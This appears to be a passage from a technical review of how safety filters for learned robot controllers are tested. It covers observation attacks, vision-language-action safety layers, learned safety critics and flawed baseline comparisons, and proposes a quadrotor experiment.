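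*SAC-Loco* (2025) uses a force gauge, which makes its test easier to repeat. Its Go2 robot switches from a compliant walking policy to a safe policy when someone drags it. The robot could pull with about 103 N forwards and 102 N backwards without losing stability. Repeating the measurement with the compliant policy alone would show how much the switching contributes.

Robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark for learned controllers, the controllers balance a pole on a cart while the pole's length changes or random noise disturbs the force on the cart. PPO trained with random pole lengths performed better than ordinary PPO when the length changed. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed the force performed well under noise but less well when the pole length changed. None of the controllers in this comparison had a safety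 filter, although the benchmark includes several.

A separate test in the benchmark gave a barrier filter a model with badly overestimated parameters and let it learn to correct the errors. After training, it satisfied the constraints about as well as PPO with a learned safety layer, with far less data. A filter can therefore recover from a wrong model, but it may allow violations while still learning.

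Some filters estimate the model error as they run. If the vehicle moves 0.2 m/s faster than its command, a *disturbance observer* can infer the drift from the difference, and the filter can lower its speed limit to compensate. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines an observer with a learned correction to the model. Its simulated tests include errors of 50 per cent in the robots' motion models. The paper compares the combination with no filter, a filter with the uncorrected model, the observer alone and the learned correction alone. The filter with the uncorrected model is needed to separate the benefit of the correction from the benefit of having a filter at all.

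### False observations

Sensor errors can make a controller unsafe even if it has almost no violations under normal conditions. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested this on controllers that were trained to limit violations but had no safety filter. An attacker changed each observation slightly, by at most 0.05 for a simulated car and 0.025 for a drone and a four-legged robot, in the simulator's units.

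The *maximum reward attack* picks the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated reward. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed but must obey a speed limit, so the attack pushes them towards exceeding it. In the Circle tasks, the most rewarding path lies outside the permitted area. The table gives the average violation cost per episode over five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed. The last column is for policies trained against a different attack, which maximises violations.

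| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, reward attack | Trained with random noise, reward attack | Trained against an attacker, reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 13.5 |
| Four-legged robot, Run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 81.0 | 5.3 |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 11.2 |
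| Four-legged robot, Circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 54.5 | 9.0 |

Training with random noise gave little protection, so a test with random sensor noise can miss most of the danger. Training against an attacker helped in every task, but it lowered the reward by 10 to 56 per cent when there was no attack. An operator who monitored only reward could also miss the attack, because in the car's Run task it raised the ordinary policy's reward from 561 to 625.

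Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to the constraint itself. When breaking a constraint would earn more reward, the best permitted policy breaks it as much as is allowed, which leaves no margin for error.

A filter helps against such attacks only if its own readings are correct. Suppose the vehicle is 2 m from the wall, but its controller receives a false reading of 4 m. A filter with a separate, accurate sensor still limits the speed to 2 m/s, but a filter that shares the controller's sensor permits 4 m/s. Reports of experiments on noisy sensing should therefore state whether the noise reaches the controller, the filter or both. If it reaches only the controller, a valid filter will prevent violations by design, and the informative result is how often the system still completes its task.

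*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, JointSAC, with safety filters and three constrained learners in 11 simulated environments. An adversary tries either to cause violations or to stop the agent from making progress. JointSAC reached violation costs near zero over five seeds. These results come from training with the adversary present, so they do not show how a finished policy would handle a new kind of disturbance.

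### A safety layer that has to find the obstacle

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a barrier filter to an existing model of this kind, π0.5, without retraining it. Their system, AEGIS, first has to work out what the robot should avoid:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way.
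2. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth measurements convert it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software removes stray points, including the 20 per cent farthest from the centre, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the main cluster.
4. The filter projects each movement command so that a second ellipsoid, around the robot's gripper, does not touch the first.

The safety theorem covers the last step and assumes the earlier steps were accurate. Removing points can by itself break that assumption. If the points lie evenly along a thin rod 25 cm long, discarding the farthest 20 per cent leaves 2.5 cm at each end outside the ellipsoid.

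Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 episodes across 16 simulated tasks with added obstacles. They first let the model control only the gripper's position, then its rotation as well.

| Test | Collision-free episodes, without / with layer | Tasks completed, without / with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Position only, all tasks | 18.7% / 77.9% | 50.9% / 68.1% |
| Position and rotation, all tasks | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |
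| Position and rotation, long tasks | 16.5% / 59.8% | 54.3% / 46.3% |

The same π0.5 policy ran with and without the layer, so the large drop in collisions is good evidence for the layer. Even with the layer, which has a safety proof, 22 to 31 per cent of episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these to misidentifying obstacles, locating them inaccurately and removing too many points. The layer also protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can hit something.

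The task success rates include episodes with collisions. In the position-only test, the success and collision-free rates with the layer add up to 146 per cent, so at least 46 per cent of episodes were both successful and collision-free. Without the layer, at most 18.7 per cent were both. The layer therefore improved safe task completion overall, although it reduced completions in the long tasks with rotation.

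Hu and colleagues also plot the margin $h$ between the two ellipsoids and find that it stays positive as the robot passes an obstacle. This confirms that the filter enforces its condition. But the margin is calculated from the estimated obstacle, so it could stay positive while the gripper hits part of the real object that lies outside the estimated ellipsoid. A test of the whole system needs an independent measurement of contact.

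The layer did not make the underlying policy more robust. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could move the gripper to heights that were rare in the policy's training data. There, the policy sometimes behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. They recommend adding such states to the training data. They also ran AEGIS on a real robot arm and report that it avoided obstacles that π0.5 alone hit, but they present the comparison as a video, without collision rates.

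*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier constraint into action generation. This could reduce conflict between the policy and the filter, but it would still protect the wrong region if the barrier were misplaced.

### When the filter is a neural network

A learned filter can be wrong even when the sensors and the dynamics match its training. *FAITH* trains a *safety critic* to estimate the greatest harm that will follow from an action if the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

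$$Q(s,a)=\max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $h$ measures harm and is positive when the system violates a constraint. A barrier function's margin has the opposite sign. A second network corrects proposals whose estimated harm is too high.

Suppose the vehicle with weak brakes is moving at 3 m/s, 2.5 m from a line it must not cross. It needs 2.25 m to stop, so braking now is safe, but if it holds its speed for another 0.2 seconds before braking, it will cross the line by 0.35 m. A critic that underestimates this distance by 0.4 m gives −0.05 m, so the filter allows the proposal to hold speed, and by the next step it is too late to stop before the line. *Turning Safety into Competence* also uses a learned critic, with a fallback policy that takes control if the filter finds no action the critic rates as safe. The fallback does not help with this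 kind of error, because the filter never rejects the dangerous proposal.

*FAITH* tests its filter on two small systems: a one-dimensional vehicle like this one and a simulated car that is rewarded for circling. The table gives the share of trials that stayed safe, averaged over three seeds. It counts only trials that started in states where safety was possible.

| Version | One-dimensional vehicle | Circling car |
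|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% |
| No training data from the backup controller | 83.9% | 97.7% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Half the maximum safety weight | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum safety weight | 0.01% | 95.3% |

One of the three seeds failed badly despite the average of 83.9 per cent. The standard deviation is 27.9 points, almost exactly the largest possible for three percentages with that average, so two seeds must have been almost perfectly safe and the third safe in only about 52 per cent of trials. The safety weight, which sets how strongly training penalises a dangerous corrected action, also affected the two systems very differently. Reducing it to a quarter caused violations in nearly every trial with the vehicle but in only about 5 per cent with the car. A learned filter that works on one system may therefore need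 new tests and tuning on another.

On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, *FAITH* had about two violations in 4,096 trials, a safety rate of 99.95 per cent. The unfiltered policy was safe in 80.4 per cent of trials. A much simpler barrier filter, which treats the robot's base as a point that can change velocity instantly, matched the 99.95 per cent at its two most cautious settings, but its return was 8 to 11 per cent lower.

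In a harder task, the robot was pushed at the start of each episode. *FAITH* was safe in 85.5 per cent of trials, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best setting of the barrier filter and 21.5 per cent without a filter. With 4,096 independent trials for each, the one-point lead over the barrier filter has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could be due to chance. The return with *FAITH* was 80, compared with 123 without a filter, because the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

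Some of the roughly 600 remaining violations may not be errors of the filter, because some pushes may be too strong for any controller. Nobody can calculate exactly which pushes those are for a humanoid, but the calculation is possible for the one-dimensional vehicle. In the vehicle trials where a violation was unavoidable, *FAITH* braked at once and kept the harm about as low as the optimal controller did.

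The real humanoid recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected area after a stronger one. *FAITH* calls these demonstrations qualitative and acknowledges that it did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. The robot scans its surroundings ten times a second, so its information can be a tenth of a second old or older. In a tenth of a second, a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm.

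### A filter that avoids what its model cannot predict

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter to avoid uncertainty as well as failure. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, uses seven neural networks to predict the machine's next state. The predictions tend to agree where the networks have plenty of data and differ elsewhere. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model, where it gains 1 point for each step in the safe and certain region and loses 100 for leaving. As the filtered controller collects new data, the certain region grows, and the next filter can permit more.

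Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart that had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Across ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures in training than each of three other methods. On the cart, it failed at most once per seed. One of the other methods, which had no safety mechanism, earned higher returns than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

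The failure counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walker 4 million, equal to 100 of the method's later rounds of data collection. The two safe-learning baselines had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it does not show that a physical robot could learn this way without damage, unless engineers already have suitable data.

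Eisele and colleagues also tested whether the models predict accurately inside the certain region. For five models from one training run on the cart, they compared predicted and actual next states on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. The region was conservative, since the models were also accurate well beyond it.

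This check used the same simulator that supplied the training data. If the cart became heavier after training, the seven networks could still agree and all be wrong, because disagreement among them shows where they lack data, not where the old data no longer describes the cart. Repeating the grid test with a different cart mass or track friction would measure this weakness directly.

In the ablations, the results also depended on how the filter was designed and trained. Dyna-SAuR describes each safety limit with a compact set of numbers that always leaves some actions permitted and some forbidden. When Eisele and colleagues let the network output the limit's coefficients directly, it did not learn a reliable filter that also allowed high returns. When they removed the extra practice near earlier failures from training, there were more failures on both tasks.

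### Records from aircraft in service

Long records of real operation include conditions that researchers did not think to simulate. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works like a backup filter. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Because the pilot is human, the system's record is evidence about a filter but not about learned controllers.

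A single event can be strong evidence that such a filter works. If a pilot loses consciousness in a steep dive and the system recovers the aircraft, investigators can calculate, without a comparison group, where it would have hit the ground. Estimating how much the system reduces the crash rate is harder, because pilot training, missions and aircraft equipment may have changed since before it was introduced. A count of rescues also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and interventions the pilot did not need.

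Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, under run-time safeguards and with safety pilots on board. A safe flight could be due to the agent, the safeguards, the pilots or easy conditions. A small number of flights without a violation is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a violation were the same on every flight, 20 flights without one would still be compatible with a chance of up to 14 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

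Flight logs can be more informative than the number of safe landings because they can record how often the agent proposed a forbidden action, how often the filter or the pilot intervened, and how close the aircraft was to its limits each time. To find out whether training with a filter made the agent more robust, researchers would also need to fly an agent trained without one in comparable conditions, with the same safeguards.

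## How filters are compared with baselines, and common faults

The measured benefit of a filter depends on the baseline, because a filter may outperform one baseline and do worse than another. Papers mostly choose from five: an unfiltered learner, an unfiltered learner with a violation penalty, a constrained learning method, a conventional controller and another filter.

### Learners without a filter

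An unfiltered learner can show how filtering affects learning speed, final return and the spread across seeds, as long as everything else is equal. It is a weak baseline for safety if its reward does not include the constraint. When the learner earns its reward on a forbidden path, as in the ceiling task of Yun and colleagues, its violations only confirm that it was not trained to respect the constraint.

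A violation penalty gives the learner that information without a filter. In the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, the penalty alone stopped nearly all speeding. The size of the penalty matters, so a fair test tries several. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their penalised baseline with three fixed weights and with one that grew during training, in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*.

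### Constrained learning methods

Constrained methods maximise the return while keeping average violations within a budget. *Lagrangian PPO* does this with a penalty weight $\lambda$ that adjusts itself:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\},$$

where $C$ is the number of violations per episode, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. With a budget of 5, a step size of 0.05 and 25 violations per episode, the weight rises by 1 at each update. It keeps rising until violations drop below 5, by which time it may be far too large. If the learner then becomes so cautious that it commits no violations, the weight falls by only 0.25 per update until violations return.

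OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, shows this oscillation over five seeds on four tasks. It attributes the problem to the difficulty of choosing the weight's initial value and learning rate. A version with a better rule for updating the weight had much smaller extremes. Constrained policy optimization also fluctuated, but less than Lagrangian PPO. The plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may omit the worst violations.

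Lagrangian PPO is known to oscillate, so training more steadily than Lagrangian PPO is weak evidence that a filter would train more steadily than ordinary PPO. A method with a budget of 5 violations per episode is working as intended when it commits 5, so its count can't be compared like for like with a filter's count of zero.

The result can also depend on the learning algorithm. *Learning When to Act*, whose controllers choose how long to wait between updates, compares its filter with Lagrangian versions of two algorithms. On a planar quadrotor with deep Q-learning, the best Lagrangian controllers waited 33 per cent less between updates than the filtered ones and exceeded the filter's tilt threshold on 35 per cent of steps. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with SAC, the Lagrangian controller waited slightly longer than the filtered one and never exceeded the threshold. The quadrotor changed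 as well as the algorithm, but reporting only the first comparison would have made constrained learning look much worse.

### Conventional controllers

Comparing a learned controller with a conventional one can reveal where learning improves performance and where it worsens it. *Learning When to Act* uses a standard linear controller as a baseline, with a formula that sets its waiting time. On the planar quadrotor, the learned controller waited 0.29 seconds between updates, compared with 0.08 seconds for the conventional one. But over runs of 50 seconds, the learned controller's typical sideways error was about 37 cm, compared with 2 cm for the conventional one. Each run started within 30 cm of the target, so the learned controller's typical error was larger than its largest starting error. It met the safety limits but did not settle at the target, which would have been easy to miss in a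 comparison with other learned controllers.

Running a conventional controller through the same filter separates the contribution of learning from that of the filter. Guo and colleagues train a network to choose waypoints for several robots. A simple hand-designed controller steers each robot towards its waypoint, and a filter restricts the commands to directions that respect the constraints. They also tested the controller and filter without the network, sending each robot straight towards its goal. Adding the network raised the share of robots that reached their goals safely from 43 to 94 per cent in one drone task, but only from 71 to 72 per cent in another task, where each robot had its own fixed goal. The hand-designed controller and filter therefore accounted for nearly all of the success in the second task.

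### Other filters

A comparison of two filters is most useful when both are well tuned. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to imitate an unsafe command while another learns the permitted rate of approach $\alpha$. On a vehicle avoiding obstacles, a projection filter had 4.8 times the cost of this method with $\alpha=0.1$ but only 1.7 times with $\alpha=10$, where cost measures deviation from the unsafe command. The paper reports only these two fixed values, so another value may give the projection filter a lower cost.

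The learned method's remaining advantage must come from permitting more actions or visiting different states, because projection already makes the smallest correction in each state under the same limits. Comparing it with a fixed filter that has a larger $\alpha$ would show how much of the advantage comes from permitting more actions.

Simpler versions of a filter are also useful baselines. Cesareo and colleagues compared their quadrotor layer, which limits tilt and makes an energy-like function decrease, with a layer that only limits tilt. On the two unseen paths, average errors were 0.107 and 0.040 m for the tilt-only layer, 0.113 and 0.042 m for the exact version of the full layer, and 0.171 and 0.165 m for plain PPO. Limiting tilt alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over PPO on these paths, although the full layer settled faster after a distant start.

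The closest baseline for the filter of Guo and colleagues would be the same waypoint learner with a barrier filter. They timed this combination and estimated that training it would take 137 hours, compared with 9.4 hours with their own filter, but they did not report its safety or success rates. The speed difference depends partly on how the barrier filter solves its optimisation problem. Cesareo and colleagues solve theirs exactly by checking 26 combinations of constraints in parallel, which is fast enough for thousands of simulations at once.

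### Three ways to make the safe method's problem easier

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies using the original source code. They found three inconsistencies and report that almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they accounted for these inconsistencies.

**Easier starting states.** Some studies restricted the starting states for the safe method only, so the ordinary learner faced a wider range. Suppose a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² starts at a random speed of up to 4 m/s towards a wall, from a random distance of up to 5 m. Its stopping distance in metres is a quarter of its squared speed, so 27 per cent of these starts lead to a crash whatever the controller does. If only the filtered learner avoids these starts, a perfect unfiltered controller will appear to fail in more than a quarter of its episodes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided this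 in one experiment by also giving unfiltered learners safe starting states.

**Learning to recover from a crash.** Some studies let the simulation continue after the unfiltered learner crashed, so it had to learn the best behaviour after a crash as well as the original task. In the pendulum task, for example, it would have to learn to swing the pendulum back up, while a filtered learner only had to keep it upright. Hamilton and colleagues argue that a crash should end the episode, but that a violation the machine could recover from, such as speeding, need not.

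Ending episodes at a violation can also put the unfiltered learner at a disadvantage, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let its episodes continue. Whether that is fair depends on whether the real machine could keep running after the same violation.

**Tuning only the safe method.** Some studies tuned the training settings of their own method but left the ordinary learner at its defaults. The tuned method then has an advantage from chance alone, because it had more attempts. If ten settings are equally good and their measured results vary only by chance, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

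A baseline can be at a disadvantage even with the same settings as the filtered method if those settings were not tuned for it. *Learning When to Act* tried 11 values for the weight that rewards long waits, then trained the unfiltered and Lagrangian baselines with weights chosen from the filtered learner's results. Another weight might have suited those baselines better. The conventional controller's formula also used only one required rate of decrease in the energy-like function for each machine, although a slower rate would have permitted waits at least as long from any given state.

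Readers cannot easily judge from Hamilton and colleagues' account how much these faults have distorted the field. In their main text, they do not name the studies they reran or give a table of results before and after correction, so readers cannot check how many studies there were or how large the improvements had been. Their experiment with 880 controllers was new work and does not report those reruns. The mechanisms are still convincing, and readers can look for each one in a paper's description of its method.

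### Single seeds, chosen checkpoints and assumed zeros

Hamilton and colleagues also complain that many studies show only one training run. Suppose two identical methods each produce a good controller with 70 per cent of seeds. If a researcher trains one method five times and keeps the best controller, but trains the other only once, the first will succeed and the second will fail in about 30 per cent of such comparisons.

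Earlier work recommends at least five seeds, which is still few when training often fails. If each seed has a 70 per cent chance of success, the difference between two five-seed success rates has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

Training software saves copies of a controller, called *checkpoints*, during a run, and choosing the best one can have a similar effect. *Learning When to Act* bases its main results on the checkpoint with the highest average reward per step. It also reports the controllers at the end of training. The table gives the average wait between updates, in seconds, over three seeds.

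| Machine | Best checkpoint: filtered / Lagrangian | End of training: filtered / Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 / 0.304 | 0.343 / 0.193 |
| Cart with pole | 0.308 / 0.149 | 0.150 / 0.121 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 / 0.188 | 0.151 / 0.132 |

On the cart and the quadrotor, the filtered learner's advantage at the end of training is smaller than one standard error, and the learner's average wait is about half what it was at the best checkpoint. An engineer can reasonably deploy the best checkpoint, but anyone claiming that training is stable has to account for the drop that followed.

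The safety figures in the same comparison have another weakness. The paper measured how often the Lagrangian controllers exceeded the filter's tilt threshold, but entered zero for the filtered controllers "by construction". According to its appendix, the proof only shows that an energy-like function decreases in a linear model, not directly that the tilt stays below the threshold. The true figure may well be close to zero, but the paper could have measured it the same way for both methods.

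### Ablations that remove two parts at once

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. The main ablation in *Learning When to Act* removes both the filter's override and its correction penalty. The penalty is large. With the weight used for the quadrotor, a step can earn at most 18 points and an override subtracts 100, so one override cancels more than five perfect steps. Separating the effects of the override and the penalty would also require testing a learner with the override but no penalty, and one with the penalty but no override.

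The Lagrangian learner is close to the second of these, since it is penalized for the same predicted violations but has no override. At the best checkpoint, it waited longer on the pendulum than the learner with neither the penalty nor the override, but not on the cart or the quadrotor. This suggests the override mattered, but the Lagrangian penalty may also have been too weak, because its weight could rise by only 0.01 per update. Starting from zero, the weight would need at least 10,000 updates to reach the 100 points that the filtered learner lost per intervention.

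The ablation by Guo and colleagues compares the steering controller alone, the steering controller with the filter, and the full method. It omits the waypoint network without the filter, so it does not show how the filter affected the network's learning.

The paper claims that the filter makes training stable because the network learns above a filter and steering controller that never change, whereas in many layered methods the lower layer also learns. A suitable baseline would have a lower layer that learns, but none of the paper's baselines does. The evidence given for stability is the small variation between runs, which is clearest in the safety rate. However, the filter keeps that rate near 100 per cent even without any learning, so it can vary little between seeds. The success rate is more informative, and its standard deviation was 3.9 percentage points in the task with bicycle-like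 robots.

### Unequal knowledge

A filter usually contains a model of the machine that the unfiltered learner does not have. Cesareo and colleagues' layer uses the quadrotor's inertia to calculate how each motor torque will change its tilt, which plain PPO has to learn by trial and error. The layer's energy condition also pulls the quadrotor towards level flight and slows its rotation, as a conventional attitude controller would. Guo and colleagues' filter enlarges the safety distance to account for how hard the robots can brake.

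An engineer who already has such a model has good reason to use it, but the comparison becomes misleading when a paper credits the improvement to safe exploration alone. Cesareo and colleagues say their tracking improved because, during training, the layer kept the quadrotor out of states from which it could not recover. The good results of the tilt-only layer fit this explanation, because that layer limits the tilt without slowing the rotation. But it also uses the inertia model, so the comparison does not rule out a benefit from the model itself. PPO commanding a conventional attitude controller based on the same inertia would be a stronger baseline.

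A filter's knowledge can also come from earlier training, as with the fallback controller of Oh and colleagues. A learning curve that starts after the filter is complete doesn't include that earlier training.

### Five recent designs

The table describes the designs of five papers from 2025 and 2026. These papers are a sample, not a survey, so the table cannot show how common each fault is. The last column shows whether researchers tested the filter under conditions it was not designed for.

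| Study | Opponents | Tuning of opponents | Training seeds | Filter removed at test? | Conditions beyond the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Plain learner; learner with a safety reward | One collision penalty | Not reported | Yes | Velocity noise, apparently also in training |
| *Learning When to Act* | Unfiltered and Lagrangian learners; conventional controllers | Weights chosen from the filtered learner's results | Three for some results, one for the rest | No | Mass changed by up to 30%; added disturbances |
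| Cesareo and colleagues | Plain PPO; simpler filters | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | New paths and distant starts, but the same dynamics |
| Guo and colleagues | Penalised and Lagrangian learners; a method with a learned barrier function | Several penalty and multiplier settings | Number not reported | No | More robots and obstacles, but the same dynamics |
| Zhao and colleagues | Barrier filters; a penalised network; another constrained network | Two fixed approach rates | Five | No | No |

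Zhao and colleagues train by imitation, so their study provides evidence about the quality of the finished controller, not about exploration. None of the five studies combines a penalised or constrained baseline, at least five seeds throughout, a test without the filter and a test with changed dynamics.

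## An experiment that would support the claims

Researchers can test all five claims in one study by training controllers with and without each part of a method, then flying every controller with the filter on and off. A simulated quadrotor with a predictive filter suits this study because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues have published most of the numbers needed to plan it.

Unlike their figure of eight, the target path should come close to the position limits but stay inside them. A competent controller could then do the task safely by itself, while an untrained one would still trigger the filter often. In other episodes, the quadrotor should hold a fixed point near a limit, because closed-loop stability is easiest to measure around a fixed target.

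### Ten ways to train and two ways to fly

The training methods differ in whether the filter corrects actions, which penalty the learner receives, and where episodes start. Ordinary resets can start an episode anywhere within the limits, while safe resets start it only in states that the filter accepts.

| | No penalty | Violation penalty | Correction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training | Ordinary resets; safe resets | Ordinary resets; safe resets | Ordinary resets; safe resets |
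| Filtered training | Ordinary resets; safe resets | Omitted | Ordinary resets; safe resets |

This gives ten training methods, or *arms*. Every controller flies both with and without the filter, so there are 20 conditions. The omitted arms would add little, because a filtered learner rarely incurs a violation penalty.

In the unfiltered arms with a correction penalty, the quadrotor executes the controller's proposed action. The software calculates the correction only to set the penalty, as in the reward-only training of Yang and colleagues.

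Everything else should be the same in every arm, including the learning algorithm, the network size and the number of interactions. If the algorithm is PPO, the training record should always keep the proposed action. For every learner, an episode should end when the quadrotor touches the ground but not when it crosses a position limit, because a real quadrotor could fly back. The filter should have the same settings in training and in tests. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted only the next correction in training but the next two in tests, so their controllers faced a slightly different filter after training.

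All controllers should fly from the same 100 test states, chosen so that a safe flight is possible from each. Two further baselines need no training:

- A predictive controller uses the filter's model, limits and optimiser, but picks the plan that tracks the path best instead of the one closest to a proposal. If it performs as well as the filtered learners, their advantage over plain PPO may come from the model rather than from safe exploration.
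- An untrained network flies through the filter. Its return shows how much of the performance the filter supplies by itself.

### Tuning every arm equally

A single setting can change the ranking of methods. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested a task in *CRAX*, a simulated benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which a robot pushes a block among hazards. When they lowered PPO's limit on the size of each update from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking a method that had outperformed them.

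Each arm should therefore get the same number of tuning runs, for example ten settings with five seeds each, with the penalty weight tuned as part of each setting. The best setting's score is usually partly due to luck, so researchers should retrain it with new seeds and report only those results. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, consider this two-stage method a reasonable starting point. They warn that it can still pick a suboptimal setting, and the narrow intervals from the second stage do not reflect that uncertainty.

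Researchers also have to decide in advance how to choose the best setting. In the quadrotor study, the best penalty weight with the filter on was not the best with it off. An engineer who plans to remove the filter should rank settings by their performance in flights without it. The setting chosen under each criterion needs its own final runs, and all the reported measures should come from the same controllers.

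### The contrast for each claim

The return during training reflects both what the controller has learned and what the filter corrects. To separate the two, researchers can save each controller at regular intervals and test the saved copies from the same starting states, with the filter on and off. They should plot the results against both the number of interactions and the hours of computing, including the hours spent building the filter and tuning.

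The experiment should measure learning speed by how soon each learner reaches the same fixed return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that their fastest filtered learner reached 80 per cent of its *own* final return seven times faster than the fastest unfiltered one, but passed a return of 200 with only 1.8 times fewer interactions. The second comparison is more useful because a learner that levels off at a poor return can reach 80 per cent of it very quickly.

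| Claim | Main measure | Contrast | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations in training | Share of training steps in violation | Filtered and unfiltered training, including the learner with a violation penalty | An unfiltered learner has about as few |
| Steadier or faster learning | Share of stalled runs and spread of final returns; interactions and hours to a fixed return | Filtered and unfiltered training with the same penalty and resets, tested with the filter on | For steadiness, as many stalled runs and as wide a spread; for speed, no worthwhile saving |
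| Closed-loop stability | Share of flights that settle at the target after a push; input-rate norm | The same controller with the filter on and off | With the filter on, flights repeatedly stop elsewhere, circle or chatter |
| Robustness | Loss of safety and return under disturbance, relative to normal conditions | Loss with and without the filter, in flight and in training | The loss is as large with the filter as without it |
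| Safer behaviour without the filter | Violations and completed flights, filter off | Filtered and unfiltered training with the same penalty and resets | As many violations, or fewer only because fewer flights complete the task |

A training run counts as *stalled* if its final return is closer to the untrained network's return when flown with the filter than to the predictive controller's return. For every condition, researchers should also report the intervention rate, the average correction size and the share of flights that complete the task. These figures would help identify a controller that stays safe by hovering in a corner or relies on the filter for most of its control.

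With ordinary resets, researchers should count separately the episodes that start in states where a violation is unavoidable.

The stability test should last much longer than a training episode. Patterson and colleagues compared time limits on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Short time limits made an algorithm look better and less variable because they cut off the episodes in which it was stuck. A five-second flight could likewise end before anyone notices that the quadrotor has stopped short of its target, which a one-minute flight would reveal. Some tests should also start with the quadrotor, a limit and the target in line, to catch stops that random starts miss.

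Before training begins, researchers should state the smallest improvement they would consider worthwhile, such as 3.8 points of return. A 95 per cent interval entirely above zero supports a benefit, and one entirely below 3.8 refutes a worthwhile improvement. An interval from 1 to 3 does both, so the benefit is real but too small to matter. An interval from −2 to 9 supports neither conclusion. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn against treating such a result as proof of no effect.

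### Disturbances up to and beyond the design bound

A predictive filter's proof assumes a bound on the model's error. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues estimated this bound by applying random actions in random states and taking the largest error in the predicted next state, 0.0205. For the real quadrotor, the largest error was 0.1267, but they considered many of the large errors outliers and set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. The quadrotor's error had therefore already reached about 2.5 times this bound before the tests began.

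Given those figures, reasonable disturbance levels to test are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times the bound. The disturbance should push steadily towards the nearest limit instead of changing at random at every step, and no controller should have trained with it. A filter with softened limits can allow small violations even when the disturbance is within the bound, so researchers also need to record how far the quadrotor goes past the limit.

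The robustness claim needs two contrasts: the same controller with the filter on and off, and filter-trained against unfiltered controllers with the filter off.

Sensor errors need a separate test that adds a fixed offset to the position reading for the controller alone, the filter alone, and both.

### How many flights can show that violations are rare

If each flight has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent flights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

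$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand flights without a violation give an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the violation rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 flights without a violation. If one violation occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and showing the same thing would take about 47,000 flights.

Running 30,000 flights is practical in simulation, where it takes 21 hours of computing at 250 steps per flight and 10 ms per step. On a real quadrotor, the same number of 15-second flights would take 125 hours in the air, not counting battery changes. Real flights can reveal chattering or a bad model, but a laboratory can seldom fly enough of them to show that violations are very rare.

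The calculation applies to one controller. Suppose one seed in 20 produces a controller that violates a constraint on every flight. If researchers train ten controllers and fly each 100 times, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten is faulty. In that case they would have 1,000 flights without a violation and might report an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, although the method's true rate is 5 per cent. The flights are not independent evidence about the method, because each controller flew 100 of them.

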